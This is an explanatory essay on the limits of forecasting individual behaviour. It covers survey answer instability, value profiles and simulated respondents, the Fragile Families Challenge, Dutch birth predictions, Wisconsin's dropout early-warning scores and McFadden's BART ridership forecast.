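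The revision also tested a complaint by Peng and colleagues that simulated respondents are closer to a generic person than to the individual they represent. Agents with only demographic facts matched the real person on 61% of answers, and matched an agent that knew nothing about the person on 75%. Agents with the interview and survey answers matched the real person on 73% and the uninformed agent on 64%. The extra information did not help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds, so their first-round choices contained predictive information that the model did not get from the interviews or surveys.

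### A person's self-agreement is not a ceiling

A forecaster's normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose a woman says yes to a question with probability 0.8 each time, independently of what she said before. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A forecaster who always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so the normalised score, accuracy divided by self-agreement, is 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The forecaster does better than the woman because the forecaster always predicts her more likely answer, while her second answer, used as a forecast of her first, is no one time in five.

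The same reasoning works for questions with more than two options. Let pᵢ be the probability that a person picks option i, and p_max the largest of these. If her answers on two occasions are independent, they agree with probability A = Σpᵢ². A forecaster who knows her probabilities, but nothing about the particular occasion, does best by always predicting her most likely answer and is right with probability p_max. It follows that

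A ≤ p_max ≤ √A.

The first inequality holds because no pᵢ is larger than p_max, and the second because p_max² is one of the terms in the sum. Both also hold for averages over many people and questions. Self-agreement is therefore the lowest accuracy such a forecaster could have. The participants' self-agreement was 81.25%, so the best possible accuracy is between 81% and 90%. The original agents therefore reached between 76% and 85% of the best possible accuracy, and the published figure of 0.85 is the top of that range.

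The true limit within this range depends on why people change their answers. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) report from 59 surveys that about 25% of respondents change their answer when asked the same question again, and that this has been so for at least 75 years. In slides on the same work, King and Jenke (2026) specify that this figure applies to questions with two options, when people do not remember being asked before and have had no material reason to change their answer.

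The political scientist Philip Converse proposed that many respondents have no real opinion and answer more or less at random. If half of respondents choose between two answers at random and the other half never change theirs, 25% will change their answer when asked again, and the best possible forecaster will be right 75% of the time. A rival theory is that respondents have settled opinions but make mistakes in reporting them. If everyone gives the wrong answer about 15% of the time, 25% will again change their answer, but the best possible forecaster will be right 85% of the time. Someone who estimated the limit on forecasting accuracy from the retest alone would therefore get the same number in both cases, although the actual limits differ.

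*Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, a presentation from the same project, supports the view that people have stable preferences but make errors when answering. It attributes the errors to mind wandering and time already spent on the task, and treats them as an inherent human characteristic. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* reports that neither better wording nor stricter screening of respondents made much difference. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offer a third explanation, that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and answer from whichever come to mind.

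These theories differ in what extra information would help a forecaster. If Zaller and Feldman are right, it would help to know what a respondent has just been reading. If people's minds wander, a forecaster might learn who is likely to make a mistake but not which answer they will give. Jenke and King (2026) find in their supplementary appendix that preoccupation predicts unstable answers, but they also describe failed attempts to control mind wandering by experiment. A forecaster who knows that a woman is preoccupied could sensibly lower the probability of her predicted answer from 90% to 75%. This would improve the Brier score but not the accuracy, because the predicted answer would stay the same.

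### Memory, changes of mind and mood

The calculations so far assume that only the person's tendencies connect the two answers. But some people remember what they said and repeat it. If the woman who says yes 80% of the time does this on half of all retests, her self-agreement rises from 68% to 84%, and the score of a forecaster who always predicts yes falls from 1.18 to 0.95, even though the forecasts are the same. Real changes of mind lower self-agreement and raise the forecaster's score. If one person in ten adopts a new opinion between the two rounds and everyone otherwise answers consistently, self-agreement is 90%, and a forecaster who gets every first-round answer right scores 1.11.

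Passing moods also lower self-agreement, but whether they lower the best possible accuracy depends on what the forecaster knows. A man might say yes on every good day and no on every bad one, and have four good days in five. If his moods two weeks apart are unrelated, his answers agree 68% of the time, the same as the woman's. Yet a forecaster who could see his mood would always be right and score 1.47. Clues to mood could have helped the agents of Park and colleagues in a similar way, because the interview and the first-round questions belonged to the same wave of the study. The transcript of an interview given in a low mood may contain clues to answers given that day, but not to those given two weeks later.

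A single retest cannot distinguish these cases, but retests at different intervals could. The table shows how often two answers would agree in four invented cases. It assumes that people always remember their first answer after a few minutes, remember it half the time after three days and never remember it after two weeks, and that their moods on different days are unrelated.

| Why answers vary | After minutes | After three days | After two weeks |
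|---|---|---|---|
| Yes with probability 0.8, independently each time | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| The same, but the person repeats remembered answers | 100% | 84% | 68% |
| Yes on good days, no on bad days | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| Settled opinions, which 10% of people change within two weeks | 100% | 98% | 90% |

When a question is repeated within minutes, the effects of memory and mood look the same, so researchers would also need to record mood or ask some people an equivalent question in different words. Asking participants whether they remember their first answer may not be enough, since Jenke and King report that people who say they remember it recall it no more accurately than people who say they don't. A third round would help to distinguish changes of mind from slips, because the third answer should usually match the second after a real change of mind and the first after a slip. But according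 to *Measuring Issue Preferences* (Cambridge University Press, published online in 2017), three rounds do not provide enough information to test how well the rival theories fit, so a decisive study would probably need at least four.

Existing studies cover parts of such a design. PPC Land reports that people change roughly 23% of their answers when asked again within a single survey. Changes of mind and the mood of the day can't easily explain so many changes in one sitting, especially since remembering an earlier answer would make people more likely to repeat it. Much of the instability must therefore come from something that varies from minute to minute. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues changed about 19% of their answers over two weeks, which is no higher than the rate within a single survey. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because the questions in that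 study had more options and included factual ones that people rarely get wrong.

Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with a study by Hout and Hastings of people who answered the General Social Survey every two years. On 108 of 131 shared questions, consistency over two weeks was higher than Hout and Hastings's reliability estimate. Changes in opinion over two years could explain this, but so could some participants remembering their answers after two weeks.

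### Splitting uncertainty with value profiles

Retests measure how much people's answers change when they are asked again. Another approach measures how much of the variation between people's answers a forecaster can predict from a description of each person. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a short description of the values behind some of a person's past ratings, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this "value profile" to give probabilities for the person's ratings of new items. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

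They measured uncertainty with the entropy of Xu and colleagues, which depends on the models available to the forecaster. Write Y for the rating, X for the item and V for the family of models. Then

H_V(Y | X) = [H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, profile)] + H_V(Y | X, profile).

The left side is the total uncertainty about a rating when the forecaster knows only the item. Sorensen and colleagues call the part in square brackets value-epistemic, because knowing the person's values removes it. They call the last term aleatoric and describe it as irreducible even when the forecaster knows those values.

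Suppose half of all raters are sensitive and call a comment toxic with probability 0.8, and the other half are tolerant and call it toxic with probability 0.2. Without a profile of the rater, the forecast is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. With a profile that identifies the rater's group, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. Value differences account for 28% of the uncertainty, and the method labels the other 72% aleatoric.

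The label may be wrong. Each sensitive rater might call the comment toxic four times out of five. Or four fifths of them might always call it toxic and the rest never would, because the comment makes fun of a religion and the profile does not mention religion. The calculation gives 0.72 bits in both cases because it uses only one rating of each item from each person. Asking the raters again would show which case holds, because they would repeat their first answer 68% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

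Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to six datasets. The four large ones each contained 37,000 to 731,000 ratings and covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments. (The "raters" in the moral judgments dataset were abstract values, rights and duties, so its results do not directly concern people.) Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved the forecasts on all four. Demographic facts helped little except with political opinions, where they were more informative than the profiles. A coarse description was often enough. Sorting raters into just two groups by their values preserved 60% of the information that past ratings provided about judgments of toxicity, and 51% of that about political opinions.

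Their results also show that much of the uncertainty they label aleatoric depends on how the person is described. Forecasts were better when the second model was given a person's past ratings instead of the profile. The profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings, so they lost up to 30%. In the example above, the profile removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty. If it lost 30% of the information, the full ratings would remove 0.40 bits, and the other 0.12 bits would count as aleatoric only because the profile omitted that information. Adding demographic facts to the profile also improved some of the forecasts.

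The remaining uncertainty also depends on which models write and read the description. Profiles written by two smaller models did not significantly improve forecasts on the toxic conversations, so almost all of the uncertainty there would count as aleatoric, even though the raters and their ratings were the same. Models that read the profiles without training on the task also forecast less well. A model that read them better would lower the remaining uncertainty further without new answers from the raters.

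### Choosing the next question

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* that a teacher who had seen a student's answers to an endless supply of questions would know everything about the student that answers can reveal. Any remaining errors in predicting the next answer would be aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about answers not yet observed, and a forecaster can estimate it without a theory of the student's abilities.

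The method first trains a language model on the answers of many other people, so that it learns which answers tend to go together. For a new person, the model simulates possible answers to each candidate question and calculates how much each would sharpen its forecasts of the answers it wants to know. If Z stands for those target answers and h for the answers so far, the value of asking question x is the expected information gain:

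EIG(x) = H(Z | h) − E[H(Z | h, answer to x)].

The forecaster asks the question with the highest value, adds the answer to h and repeats the calculation. A question is worth asking only if its answer helps predict something else the forecaster wants to know. In the toxicity example, a question that reveals whether a rater is sensitive or tolerant has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. Asking her to toss a coin and report the result has an expected gain of zero, even though nobody can predict her report.

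Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,498 political questions from opinion surveys, 938 mathematics questions from an online tutoring service, and a game of Twenty Questions about 800 objects, in which an AI model generated the answers. In each of 10,000 trials, the forecaster could choose from 20 questions to ask and then predicted the answers to five others. On all three datasets, the method was more accurate than both an untrained model asking random questions and a trained model asking the questions worded most like the five targets. Its stated confidence also closely matched its accuracy. Planning several questions ahead improved the results but required more computing.

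The method helped most with unusual answers. For answers that fewer than 30% of people would give, the percentage gain in accuracy over asking random questions was about five times as large as for all answers in the opinion surveys, and more than ten times as large in the other two datasets. This makes sense because a few well-chosen questions can show that someone differs from the majority. But the comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Forecasts of rare answers probably start from a low accuracy, so a small improvement looks large as a percentage. Also, nobody knows in advance which of a person's answers will be rare.

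The forecaster's estimate of what it could still learn depends on how good its model is. When Wang and colleagues used the untrained model to choose questions by expected information gain in Twenty Questions, it did almost 15% worse on the unusual answers than with random questions, because its estimates of which answers would be informative were wrong.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on when the person will give the answers being predicted. Asking a respondent a hundred more questions this afternoon would reveal a good deal about her present mood, so the uncertainty that mood adds to this afternoon's answers is epistemic. The uncertainty that mood adds to next month's answers is closer to aleatoric, because no number of questions today would reveal how she will feel then.

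### Poll totals and advice to one person

The reason individual answers vary hardly matters for a poll total, because independent deviations largely cancel out over many people. But the forecast that is most accurate for each individual gives the wrong total. If every respondent says yes with probability 0.8, that forecast is yes for everyone, which is right 80% of the time but puts the total at 100%. A pollster should add up the probabilities instead, and should not choose a simulation by its normalised accuracy.

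Errors that the simulated respondents share do not cancel out when their answers are averaged. Even when given interviews and survey answers, the agents in the revised study by Park and colleagues missed the average answer to a question by 0.16 standard deviations, about five times the sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people. Their answers also varied less than those of the real participants. Correcting these errors would help a pollster more than finding out why one respondent changed her mind.

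An adviser to one person cannot rely on averaging over people. Suppose a financial adviser asks a client whether she would keep her shares through a crash, and she says yes with probability 0.8 each time. Repeating the question helps the adviser learn her usual view. The majority of three independent answers matches it 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a single answer. But if she acts as variably as she answers, an adviser who knows her usual view perfectly still has a 20% chance of being wrong about what she will do in the next crash. The adviser could reduce that chance only by learning what makes her say no.

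The adviser should also ask on different days. If the client's answer depends on her mood that day, asking three times in one meeting will probably produce the same answer three times.

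## School grades and other outcomes six years ahead

A forecaster looking years ahead has to allow for everything that happens to the person in the meantime, as well as the slips and moods that make people change their answers within a fortnight. Researchers have repeatedly tried to make such forecasts from an American survey of children born around 2000, and most of the forecasts have been inaccurate. The error could come from unforeseeable events, questions the survey didn't ask, or too few families to learn from.

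### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, known until 2023 as the Fragile Families study, follows several thousand children from 20 large American cities. An unusually high proportion of them had unmarried parents. Researchers questioned the parents around the child's birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. At various points they also questioned teachers and carers, visited homes and tested the children. They returned when the children were 15.

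*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on this survey. The 160 teams had access to 12,942 features of each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9. To train their models, they also had the outcomes at age 15 for 2,121 families. They then forecast six outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether there had been an eviction, a layoff or job training.

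Grades are the child's self-reported average in English, history, mathematics and science, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best R² for grades was 0.19, compared with 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. A linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winning models.

An R² of 0.19 means that the squared errors were 19% smaller than if the forecaster had guessed the average for everyone. Typical errors were therefore only 10% smaller, since √0.81 is 0.9. If forecasts and grades both follow bell curves, a forecaster this good will correctly pick which of two pupils gets higher grades about 64% of the time.

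The ranking of the models was also unstable. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of such competitions, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note that when the organisers resampled the test families, a different model predicted grades best more than half the time. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The models usually did badly on the same families, perhaps because every team lacked the same information or had too few families to learn from.

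### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

Some of the organisers interviewed families to find out what the models had missed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. It is the published version of the preprint that divided error into irreducible error and learning error. The researchers chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's forecast, along with some whose grades it had forecast well. The main interviewer didn't know the forecast or the grades, but a second interviewer knew both and could ask further questions at the end.

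The interviews gave real examples of the three sources of irreducible error from the earlier gym example: later events, unrecorded facts and facts recorded too crudely.

Bella's parents married soon after she was born, both had steady work, and her mother remembered her as a friendly child who went to school and played. Her father died unexpectedly after the age-9 interview, so no survey at age 9 could have recorded his death. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out.

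Charles's grades also fell because of something that happened after the records ended, but the cause was temporary. He attended an online school and usually did well, working in the dining room under his parents' supervision. In the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had forecast an average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement during school, and he got As again.

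The forecast may have been about right for Charles as a pupil, even though it was badly wrong about that term. If so, a forecaster could do better by predicting his average over several terms. Suppose 70% of the variation in a single term's grades comes from lasting differences between pupils and 30% from things that affect only that term. A forecaster who knew everything about the lasting differences would reach an R² of 0.70 for one term. Over four terms the temporary effects partly cancel, and the same forecaster would reach 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3/4), or about 0.90. The true proportions in the Challenge are unknown. Forecasters also don't always need the longer average. A school deciding whom to call this month needs to predict terms like the one Charles had, and would learn more from last week's missing homework than from a survey taken six years earlier.

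Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the model's forecast of 3.04. When she was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that qualified her for a better school. All this happened early enough for the survey to have recorded it if anyone had asked about the wider circle of people who looked after her.

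In Hennessey's case, the survey did include the relevant question. At age 9, she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close", to describe how close she felt to her mother. In the interview, she described physical fights, being ignored when she needed help, and her mother calling the police on her. A child with a slightly distant mother could have given the same survey answer, so the model could not distinguish the two situations. It forecast a grade average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

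These stories show that irreducible error exists in this task, but not how large it is. The researchers looked for surprising cases, and people who know how a story ended can usually find a reason for the ending. Some children keep up their grades after a parent dies, so a forecaster who had known about Bella's father would still have been unsure. The interviews also didn't reveal a few extra questions that would have helped with most children. One boy had a wealthy family in another state as mentors, and another had a landlord who built a gym in the basement for him. A survey would need many questions to catch such things, and most of the answers would be irrelevant to most children.

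### More families or more questions

People often suggest using more data to improve poor forecasts, which Lundberg and colleagues point out could mean more families or more features. Adding families reduces only learning error, so a million more would not separate Hennessey from the other children who ticked "not very close". Adding features can separate children who used to look alike, but it can also raise learning error, as adding tiredness did for the gym with only five days of records.

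Ordinary linear regression shows how large the rise in learning error can be. A regression with k features, n training cases and irreducible error σ² has a learning error of roughly σ²k / (n − k − 1) when the features follow bell curves. Suppose that, even with unlimited data, four features leave 85% of the variation in grades unexplained and a thousand features leave 60%. With the total variation set to 1, the errors are as follows.

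| Features | Training families | Irreducible error | Learning error | R² on new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,121 | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.85 | below 0.001 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2,121 | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

With 2,121 families, the thousand-feature regression predicts worse than guessing the average, although its features contain much more information about the children than those of the four-feature regression. With 20,000 families, it does more than twice as well as the four-feature regression. Extra families barely improve the four-feature regression because it is already close to the best it can do.

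Modern machine-learning methods reduce this problem by ignoring most features or giving them less weight. But the choice of which features to ignore depends on data from the same 2,121 families. In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, an expert cuts the list to 1,000 features and allows only straight-line effects and interactions between pairs, which still leaves 500,500 coefficients to estimate. If all 12,942 original features were yes-or-no questions, the number of possible sets of answers would have 3,896 digits.

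Knowledge from outside the data could make up for some of the missing families. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone knows enough about the course of people's lives to choose a small set of features that would give accurate forecasts. They seem right, but the Challenge's four-variable model suggests that expert knowledge still helps. One expert chose its variables, and its forecasts were nearly as accurate as the best from 160 teams that had thousands of variables to use.

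### Hundreds of outcomes and one good predictor

Grades might just have been an unlucky choice of outcome. To check, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, an October 2026 preprint by Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, used the same survey to forecast 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from household income to whether the child had taken honours courses and whether the home was dark inside. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, used an automatic procedure to select one, and tested it on families not included in its training data. So far they have used only half the sample, 2,121 families, and have kept the other half to check their results.

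The median R² was 0.03. The researchers also fitted a regression on the single feature most closely related to each outcome, and the winning model's median gain over this regression was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was only 0.06.

For 31% of the outcomes, the one-feature regression beat the model that the selection procedure picked, even though the regression was itself a candidate. With so few families, a model can look best by luck. A forecaster also has to rely on limited data to choose among thousands of models, and the harm from choosing badly sometimes outweighed the benefit of having more models to choose from.

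Height was one of the few outcomes for which the elaborate procedure seemed to have found something. Using thousands of models, it reached an R² of 0.62 for measured height, against 0.33 for a regression that used only the child's sex. But when the researchers added one feature by hand, the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62.

Height is easy to forecast because children who are tall for their age at 9 tend to be tall at 15. Household income (0.53) and whether the parents were married to each other (0.63) were also among the most predictable outcomes, and both usually change slowly. Lundberg and colleagues had suggested that forecasts would be more accurate when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide, or when they are made only a day or so ahead. However, Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes concerning only the parents were more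 predictable than those concerning only the child (median R² of 0.11 and 0.02), even for outcomes the survey had never measured before. This may be because adults' lives are more settled than teenagers'.

Scales that combine several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. One would expect this difference if some of the error comes from temporary influences, like Charles's term in the basement, that partly cancel out when researchers average several measurements.

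The 484 outcomes include many that nobody would want to forecast, so the median is a poor guide to how predictable any particular outcome of interest is. The procedure also used standard methods with at most 50 features at a time, and newer methods might do better. More importantly, a low R² doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible. With 2,121 families, a large part of it could still be learning error. To separate the two, researchers need a population large enough for learning error to become small.

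### Six million people and a question about having children

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers forecast which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people, which recorded their income, education, housing, family and neighbourhood going back to 1995. All the teams could use a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. Unlike the registers, it recorded whether and when people intended to have children.

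The competition used a measure called the F1 score. Precision is the share of the people forecast to have a child who did have one, and recall is the share of the people who had a child whom the model had identified. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for perfect forecasts. The best survey model scored 0.76, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%. The best register model scored 0.59, with 55% and 64%. A regression that used only the survey's question about intentions scored 0.64, and most of the submitted survey models failed to beat it.

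The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey model and 0.59 for the register model make the survey model's advantage look much larger than it is. In the survey, 22% of people had a child, against 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. After the researchers matched the birth rates, the survey model scored 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.69 that includes the register model's score. The survey model still did better in a fairer test, which applied both models to the same people. Its mean squared error was lower by 0.03, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.05.

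A model trained on fewer than a thousand cases beat one trained on about four million. When Sivak and colleagues trained the register model on samples of different sizes, it improved little beyond about 100,000 people. Teams using very different methods, including a language model trained on life histories written out as text, got similar scores. Both results suggest that little learning error remained in the register forecasts, at least for methods like these, and that the main obstacle was information missing from the registers. A woman who says she plans to have a child within two years has already taken into account her relationship, her finances and her feelings about children, so her answer to one question gives the forecaster a summary of them all.

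The registers did contain some information that the survey lacked. Among people with both forecasts, adding the register model's forecast to the survey model raised the F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68.

Sivak and colleagues also tried to estimate how accurate such forecasts could ever be. They simulated people whose age, relationship status and intentions were known, and who always acted on those intentions. Chance determined how quickly couples conceived, whether a pregnancy ended in a birth, and whether contraception failed. The best possible F1 score for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Actual forecasts scored well below this range.

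That range is a useful benchmark, but it isn't a limit on every forecaster. Someone with medical records would know which women were already pregnant at the end of 2020, and could be nearly certain about births that the simulation treats as partly chance. Sivak and colleagues accept that some of the chance in their simulation may be epistemic, since genes and environment affect fertility. They also think they have probably left out a good deal of chance, because job loss, illness and separation affect births too.

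### Whether anyone can know the limit

Yan and Rahal direct their argument that the limit to prediction is unknowable (see the first section) particularly at the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues. They object to describing some life outcomes as difficult to predict without adding "with the information now available", because forecasters might one day have data that nobody has thought of collecting and methods that nobody has invented. Nobody can know how much of the remaining error is aleatoric until someone has removed all the reducible error.

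Yan and Rahal divide the reducible error into three parts, which come from an imperfect model, a badly measured outcome, and missing or badly measured features. The error that would remain with perfect measurement and a perfect model is aleatoric. Hennessey shows how this differs from the scheme of Lundberg and colleagues. The survey offered no answer worse than "not very close", and in their scheme this adds to irreducible error, because no algorithm can recover the difference from the recorded answers. Yan and Rahal count the same error as reducible, because a better questionnaire would remove it.

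Lundberg and colleagues can fairly reply that they define irreducible error relative to a task, which consists of a set of features, an outcome and a way of drawing the training cases. They say explicitly that changing the task can reduce the error, so they make no claim about what a future forecaster with other features could do. On this reading, the two sides disagree mostly about what "irreducible" means.

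Yan and Rahal worry that readers will take "irreducible" to mean permanent and conclude that policies based on better forecasts are not viable. New kinds of data sometimes improve forecasts. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 forecast their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. If the survey had not collected essays, researchers would have counted the resulting error as irreducible.

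Irreducible error is also hard to measure, even when it is defined relative to a task. A direct measurement would compare the grades of many children with identical records, but with 12,942 features, the survey almost certainly has no two such children. The winning R² of 0.19 implies that irreducible error is at most about 81% of the variation in grades, give or take sampling error. The true figure could be 75% or 40%, since the Challenge's results are consistent with both.

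Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion. They argue that low scores could show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible forecast from the given features. Missing features and a poor choice of outcome would also have to be ruled out as explanations. The Challenge's models were varied enough, but it had too few families for so many features, and the interviews revealed missing features. Other outcomes have also proved more predictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Zheng and Cheng in which the R² for the hourly wages of people in their forties reached 0.53. They do accept that forecasts of individual lives from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young people in disadvantaged groups.

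That modest conclusion is enough for a bounded predictor, such as a school that has to decide this year whom to help. The school needs to know how accurate the forecasts are with the records it has or could realistically collect.

### Whether individual scores help pupils to graduate

For about a decade, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and school size. Schools received the scores while pupils were in grades 5 to 8, several years before graduation. The state advised schools to attend first to the pupils labelled high risk, about 11% of the total.

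In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the forecasts for about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. When a pupil who graduated on time was paired with one who did not, the on-time graduate had the better score 80% of the time.

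Perdomo and colleagues contrast this accuracy with earlier findings that life outcomes are hard to predict. But the contrast depends partly on the measure. From the published graduation rates and the proportion of pupils with each label, one can work out that the three labels have an R² of only about 0.12. They separate a small group with a much higher risk from everyone else, yet most pupils in that group graduate anyway. (This doesn't mean that graduation is harder to forecast than grades. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is difficult to compare between outcomes that are not equally common.)

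The scores also ranked some pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white pupils scored around 0.35 and non-white pupils closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the white pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally. This is a learning error, and the state could have corrected much of it by comparing past scores with past results for each group.

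Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils were almost identical, so a difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label and whatever help came with it. The label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2 to 12, so the effect could be large or absent. The comparison also doesn't measure the label's effect on pupils far below the cut-off, who may respond differently to help.

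*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of a pupil's results changes nothing unless someone acts on it, for instance by offering tutoring or money. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin never told schools what to do with the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether schools needed individual scores at all. Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, the available facts about individual pupils are only weakly related to who graduates. The researchers propose using only information about schools and districts to decide where help should go. They accept that individual scores are slightly more accurate, but argue that the difference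 doesn't matter for this decision. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the simpler approach would also be "much more actionable". A state can give more money or staff to a school without first ranking its pupils.

The argument depends on whether tutoring helps all pupils equally or helps those at higher risk more. Suppose a state has 100 tutoring places. It could fill them with pupils whose average dropout risk is 30% if it used individual scores, or 20% if it used school-level information. If tutoring raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces five extra graduates either way, and the individual scores add nothing. If it instead enables one in six of the pupils who would otherwise have dropped out to graduate, it produces five extra graduates with individual scores and about 3.3 without them. The scores then add about 1.7 graduates per 100 places, which the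 state would have to weigh against the cost of producing the scores.

Perdomo and colleagues assume something like the first case, in which help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. That may be true of measures such as smaller classes, but not of others, such as a counsellor who persuades pupils to stay when they are about to leave. They also caution against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. In a district where rich and poor children attend the same schools, a school's average would be much less useful for identifying who needs help. For Wisconsin, a record of which pupils received which kind of help would have been more useful than a more accurate score, because it could have shown which of the two cases applied.

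## How many commuters will take a new train

A state can decide which schools need money without scoring every pupil, and a railway can plan its service with even less detail about individuals. It needs to know roughly how many commuters will come, but not which ones. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden forecast how many commuters would ride Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. His total was almost exactly right, even though his model left much about each commuter unexplained.

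### The BART forecast

Transport planners at the time relied on gravity models. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, explains that these models divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. Adding up trips by zone loses useful information, such as whether a traveller had a car available. Planners also couldn't get a useful answer from a gravity model about a rerouted bus or a new railway.

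McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers' choices instead. His team surveyed Bay Area residents in 1972 and again, on a larger scale, in 1973, then went back to the same people in 1975, when BART was running. They fitted a model to trips made before BART opened and used it to calculate each person's probability of driving alone, sharing a car, taking the bus or taking BART. Adding up all the commuters' probabilities for one way of travelling gives the number expected to use it. *Decisiones económicas* (McFadden, 2001), the Spanish translation of his Nobel lecture *Economic Choices* (2000), gives the results for 631 commuters. The standard errors, in percentage points, reflect how precisely the team estimated the model's parameters.

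| Journey to work | Forecast share | Standard error | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

The official 1973 forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden attributes this figure to loose gravity-model calculations "with a dollop of BART boosterism". BART's initial forecast of total ridership for 1975 was also too high. It predicted 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).

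McFadden's forecast was off by only 0.1 percentage points, which makes his model look better than it was, and he says in the lecture that his team was lucky. The standard error was 2.5 points, so any share from about 1% to 11% would have been compatible with the forecast, though 15% would not. He also says that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and how many would use the bus once BART was open. The first error would tend to raise the BART forecast and the second to lower it, so they probably partly cancelled, but only in the total. A planner who used the same model to decide how much parking to build at the stations would probably have built too little, because the model understated passengers' need to reach BART by car.

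The comparison with the official forecast also favors the model a little. The calculation in the lecture uses the travel options each commuter had after BART opened, so it tests whether the model could predict choices once the service was known. Nobody making a forecast in 1973 could be sure how fast or frequent the trains would be.

The lecture also groups the forecasts by what people went on to do, which shows how much less accurately the model predicted individual choices. The 39 commuters who took BART had received an average BART probability of 29%, against 5% for everyone else. The model therefore picked out likely riders, but about 29 of the 40 riders it predicted came from adding up small probabilities for people who did not ride. Commuters who shared a car had received, on average, a 55% probability of driving alone and only a 28% probability of sharing. Across all 631 people, the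 option each commuter chose had received an average probability of 55%. A forecaster who knew the final shares in advance and used them as the probabilities for every commuter would have averaged 42%.

### From utilities to probabilities

McFadden used a random utility model. Utility is economists' term for a number that measures how good an option is for a person, who takes the option with the highest utility. The analyst splits it into two parts,

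U = V + ε,

where V is the part that the analyst can calculate from recorded features such as time and cost, and ε is everything else that matters to the person.

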